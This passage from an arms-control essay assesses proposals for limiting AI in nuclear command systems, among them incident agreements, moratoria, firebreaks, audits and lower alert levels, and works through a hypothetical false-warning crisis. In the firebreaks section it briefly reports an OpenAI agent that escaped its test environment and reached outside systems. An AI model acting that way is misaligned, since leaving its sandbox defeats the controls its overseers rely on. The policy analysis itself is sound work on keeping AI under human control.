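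John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become far less frequent, but Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. It also could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as those in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

Three months later the two governments agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices, so it presumably finds them useful.

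However, a launch notice has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the warning crews. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they ruled out an attack.

### Accident notices and common standards for AI

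Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those they deploy near each other, and report accidents before a rival mistakes them for attacks. The agreement could build on the talks the United States and China hold on maritime incidents.

This agreement would be harder to verify than the naval one, because a captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing, but nobody can tell by looking whether a drone chose its own course. Each side would have to take the other's word for it, so Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. A government may also not understand its own accident, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that a state unable to explain a failure, or to promise that it won't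 happen again, will struggle to win back a rival's trust.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives a much longer list of confidence-building measures. The Institute for Security and Technology study, which the US State Department sponsored, sorts the measures into four groups and ranks the options in each by how much effort and cooperation they need.

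| Kind of measure | An easy step | A hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | An official states that the country will not build an AI "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement limiting AI in their forces |
| Safety standards | An official promises testing standards for the country's own nuclear systems | Several countries agree on standards and let inspectors check them |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI incident | The American, Russian and Chinese presidents share a hotline |
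| Education and shared knowledge | A ministry briefs its own staff on AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

The engineers who took part warned that governments in a race to the bottom would probably cut testing short. Common standards address that danger, because an official under pressure to hurry could point out that rivals have promised to run the same test. But a government that shares its test methods in too much detail may help rivals improve their systems. That could be a benefit for early warning, as Schelling recognised, but it is harder to accept for software that finds targets.

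In the study's crisis exercise, players trusted human advisers more than machines. Some were not comfortable relying on the AI tools but still wanted to leave them running during the crisis to measure their accuracy. A prediction that staff had put on the screen only as a trial could easily sway a frightened leader. Any government could avoid this by keeping untested tools out of the room in a crisis, without asking a rival to do the same.

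### The Rome Declaration and the replies to it

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the popes' summer residence near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The group adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

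The participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also asked nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards against manipulation by AI, prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning. The last two requests would give leaders the most extra time, and neither depends on AI. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts had proposed similar ideas a year earlier in Chicago, in *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025).

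"Reckless" is a weak word for a treaty, because every government will describe its own work as careful. The declaration also covers job losses, the liability of AI companies and the abolition of nuclear weapons. This breadth may have helped such a varied group to agree, but it gives diplomats few specific terms to negotiate.

The most detailed reply is the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), by Nikita Gryazin. He takes the treaty seriously but expects it to take a long time, and wants governments to start with voluntary measures. He models these on the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information, give notice of large exercises and consult when tensions rise. In an AI version, countries might begin by stating how they keep humans in control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

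The Vienna Document's record is mixed. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer. A consultation rule could not stop a government that had decided to invade, but Russia's silence was a useful warning to other states.

Gryazin also sets out a minimum standard for human control. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. This standard is more specific than any nuclear-armed state's pledge, and it would have helped in the earlier hypothetical case of the mislabelled lorries.

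Other responses were supportive. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) endorsed the call to act and called the promise to keep a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". Clarke's September article quoted two scientists and Gryazin but no government.

### Limits on what AI may do

Governments could define "reckless" by agreeing on a threshold. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states score each AI system before adding it to their nuclear forces. Part of the score would reflect the technology, including how well people can understand its conclusions, how often it makes confident mistakes and how easily someone could hack it. The rest would depend on how much the system does without a person and how much harm a failure could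 do in its role.

The five would then observe a moratorium on high-risk models in the most sensitive jobs. Saltini rates routing messages as low impact, analyzing sensor data as moderate, and finding targets or suggesting action in a crisis as high. Automatic retaliation is in a category above these. The moratorium would almost certainly cover a language model that ranks strike options.

The moratorium might not cover an early-warning program, since sensor analysis counts only as moderate risk. But Saltini elsewhere rates an unreliable program that reads satellite images as high risk, so a government could argue for either rating. The paper leaves the numbers and the cut-off to the five states. The moratorium would last until the technology was "entirely interpretable", a condition that large models may never meet. Governments might prefer to sign a moratorium they could leave by passing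 a demanding test.

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes "firebreaks", automated barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants no physical connection between AI that helps with early warning and launch authority. Without one, neither a fault nor a hacker could turn the AI's output into an order. Gryazin supports layered barriers of this kind, citing an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and reached outside systems. He adds that this doesn't show a language model could break into nuclear command.

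An officer can still relay a false conclusion across the gap by telephone. This firebreak would therefore prevent an automatic launch, which most nuclear-armed states have already disavowed, but it would not make the warning more accurate. Kimball's other, more ambitious firebreak would forbid AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones once a nuclear war had begun. That would also rule out the targeting software that Pranay Vaddi hoped might reduce the number of weapons needed. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission, so the United States might have a lot to give up.

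Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gathered 20 specialists the day before the laureates met. Their ideas included stronger checks that orders are genuine, interlocks (devices that block one action until another has happened) and restrictions on silent software updates. The restrictions on updates deserve more attention than they have received. A program that passed its tests in January may behave differently in March because a contractor has changed a few lines of code. Officers would keep trusting it because of the older version's record. A rule requiring someone to retest every update and tell the operators about it would be cheap to follow, and no foreigner would need to see the code.

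### Reviews, reports and audits

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, a hacker or a disobedient officer could cause a launch. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Gryazin wants reviews to examine whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs of AI tools, who is responsible for each step and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Governments would repeat the reviews as the technology changed.

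Reviewers could, for example, feed false missile tracks into a warning program during drills and count how many the officers catch. If officers caught all 30 planted errors, reviewers could be 95 percent confident only that officers would miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 drills without a mistake. Officers who expect a drill are also probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

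In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) adds that military officials should report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors should check their practices. In his July speech, he suggested that states report to a standing group of government experts. This would go well beyond the voluntary sharing that resolution 80/23 asked for.

Audits would work against a race to the bottom, since an official who wanted to skip a test would have to explain why to somebody outside the programme. They would also reverse the direction of recent American policy, which has halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office. Choosing the auditors would be difficult. A country's own inspectors could see secret systems, but rivals would have little reason to believe them. Rivals would find foreign inspectors more convincing, but no military is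 likely to give them that access.

### A ban on interfering with nuclear command

The Rome Declaration and the Pugwash workshop both supported agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. Such agreements would bar states from hacking these systems, jamming their links and planting false data in the programs that process their sensor readings. This would ease the fear of decapitation that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, so leaders would have less reason to issue orders early or to let junior officers launch alone.

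Such a ban would be hard to keep where nuclear and conventional forces share networks. An American commander fighting over Taiwan would want to disrupt the Chinese networks that guide conventional missiles, and might cut a nuclear link by accident. To avoid this, China would have to reveal which networks are nuclear, which would give the United States a list of targets if the ban failed. A country can reduce the problem by separating its nuclear networks from its conventional ones, but Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate them further.

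A ban on sabotaging command networks that still allowed spying would not reassure a government that found spying code in its network, because code that copies messages often gives its owner the access needed to shut the network down. Banning spying too would deprive governments of intelligence they value highly, including some that reassures them, as reports from the Stasi's spy at NATO could in 1983.

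Some enforcement may be possible because a state can search its own computers for foreign code, so it might find evidence of a violation without inspecting anything in the other country. It would still have to work out who put the code there, and it could not be sure that it had found all of it.

### How the proposals match the danger

A useful rule should lower the fear of a disarming strike, give leaders more time to decide, or protect testing and human review from cuts.

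| Proposal | Fear of a disarming strike | Time to decide | Testing and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Lowers it a little by explaining accidents | No direct effect | No effect |
| Common testing standards | Little effect | Little effect | Protects them if states comply |
| Moratorium on high-risk AI | Lowers it only if the ban covers targeting | May help if it keeps fast, unreliable advice away from leaders | Protects them strongly |
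| Firebreaks | Lowers it only through the ban on AI targeting | Adds a short delay before launch | Protects approval of a launch |
| Fail-safe reviews | Little effect, since results stay secret | Helps if reviewers look for it | Protects them |
| Reports and audits | Lowers it if rivals believe them | No direct effect | Protects them strongly |
| Ban on interfering with command | Lowers the fear of decapitation | Helps, since leaders can afford to wait | No effect |
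| Lower alert levels | Lowers it if both sides comply | Helps most | Leaves more time for review |

The proposals are strongest on testing and review. They do much less to restrain AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers, even though such tracking contributes most to a rival's fear of a disarming strike. The Pugwash specialists listed AI that enables counterforce strikes among the uses that most need rules, but did not work out a limit on it.

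Kimball also wants the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. He counts fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and 96 for Britain and France together. A freeze would be far easier to verify than any rule about software, because much of it could be checked by satellite. But without limits on tracking, a freeze could alarm China by preventing it from adding launchers to make up for those it expected AI to find.

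### A false warning during a naval clash

A hypothetical crisis shows how some of these rules might work together. An uncrewed American patrol vessel rams a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea because of a navigation fault. The frigate opens fire, an American destroyer fires back, and both countries raise their readiness. Four hours later, a Chinese warning program mistakes sunlight on high clouds for missiles from an American submarine. Such missiles would take ten minutes to arrive, and the alert reaches leaders with about six minutes left.

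Without any rules, Chinese leaders assume that the ramming was deliberate and put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 percent. The program combines the infrared and radar data and displays a single confirmed attack. It has the same error rates as the warning system in the earlier example, so its alarm raises the chance to about 91 percent.

Now suppose the two countries have an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Within an hour of the collision, the US Navy reports the fault and sends technical details. Chinese officers find the explanation plausible, and their leaders put the chance of an attack at only 1 in 1,000. The same false alarm then raises their estimate to about 50 percent.

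A second rule might require officers to see each sensor's readings separately. If radar should have detected 90 percent of real missiles by this point but shows none, the estimated chance of a real attack falls again.

| | After the alarm alone | After officers see that the radar shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No believable explanation for the collision | 91% | 50% |
| Believable explanation for the collision | 50% | 9% |

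If Chinese leaders would launch only when they were 90 percent sure of an attack, either rule alone would be enough to stop them. If American advances in tracking had lowered their threshold to 40 percent, stopping them would take both. A rule about radar displays can therefore fail because a targeting program it doesn't cover has lowered the threshold for launch.

The hotline would help most in the four hours before the alarm. With six minutes left, an American denial would prove little, since an attacker would also deny the attack. Lower alert levels would change the outcome the most. If Chinese crews needed an hour to prepare their missiles, everyone would learn within ten minutes that no warheads had landed. But the exchange of fire might already have led both sides to ready their weapons, and each would have seen the other doing it. China would also have to be confident that enough of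 its missiles would survive a real attack.

In this scenario, the incident agreement helps only if Chinese officers believe the American explanation. They will probably believe it more readily if they have met the same American officers every year, as American and Soviet naval officers did after 1972.

### Why agreements of this kind are rare

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked alike. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a similar instrument for checking whether an AI program will give dangerous advice.

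Wehsener and colleagues mention one possible substitute, a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A government might use one to prove that its warning program had passed an agreed test while keeping the program secret. The government would still have to convince a rival that its command posts were running the same program.

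The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent for rules on military AI. It bans a whole class of weapons, but decades of talks have failed to produce a system of inspections, largely because the same laboratories and methods serve medicine and industry. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Military AI may be even harder to check, since an engineer can copy or alter software in seconds.

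Inspection can also endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

Nuclear command posts seem likely to fail this test. A state with ten command posts might secretly run a forbidden program at one of them. Inspectors who choose three posts at random would have only a 30 percent chance of finding it, and they would need to visit eight for an 80 percent chance. If the state believes that more than three visits would let a rival learn how to disable its command system, no number of visits will satisfy both sides.

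States may also want to wait until they know what a technology can do. Perry World House counts the wish to stay flexible among the obstacles to an agreement on AI, citing Justin Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026). In principle, uncertainty could make agreement easier. Suppose two rivals are considering a ban on AI that tracks submarines, and whoever masters it first will gain 10 while the other loses 12. If each has an even chance, each expects to lose 1 without a ban, so both should sign. But if each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 1.2 and refuses. A side that has already pulled ahead has even less reason to sign.

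The countries most tempted to automate, such as North Korea, may also be the least willing to sign. Horowitz points out that a state worried about losing its leaders in a sudden attack may value an automatic trigger more than it fears an accident.

An agreement might even increase the danger by reassuring people too much. Officers may question a warning program less once it has passed an international audit, which would worsen automation bias. Politicians who have promised to keep a human in the loop may feel they have dealt with the problem and stop funding the sensors and training that person needs to do the job.

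### What states can do without an agreement

Perry World House thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Because militaries absorb new technology slowly, a rule agreed now could stay relevant for years. Commercial companies also build much of the technology, and their standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments could cite those standards in an agreement without describing a secret programme. Relying on commercial standards would work better for general-purpose models than for software that a military laboratory builds to analyse missile tracks.

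The Pugwash specialists argued that governments should not wait for perfect verification before agreeing on basic principles. The Soviet biological programme is a serious objection, but states have more reason to cheat on some rules than on others. Cheating on a biological weapons ban gave a state an extra weapon, whereas secretly removing the safeguards from its own warning system would mainly increase its chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Rules about warning and human review could therefore work fairly well without inspectors. A rule against tracking submarines probably couldn't, because a state that broke it might gain an advantage.

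For the same reason, governments can adopt many of the safeguards without a rival's consent. They can label every assessment that AI helped produce, keep the original sensor readings on a separate screen, retest each software update and plant false alarms in drills. None of these steps reveals where any weapon is.

A government could then publish the procedures without the technical details. Rivals could not confirm the procedures, but they could ask specific questions about them at the next meeting and copy them. Pakistan and India might gain the most, since neither has much time to correct the other's mistakes.

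A government acting alone can do much less to calm a rival's fear of a disarming strike. If it stopped using AI to look for the rival's mobile launchers, it would give up a military advantage and could not easily prove that it had stopped. But it could keep drones and short-range missiles at a distance from those launchers, much as Geist and Lohn suggested, and the rival could see that it had done so.
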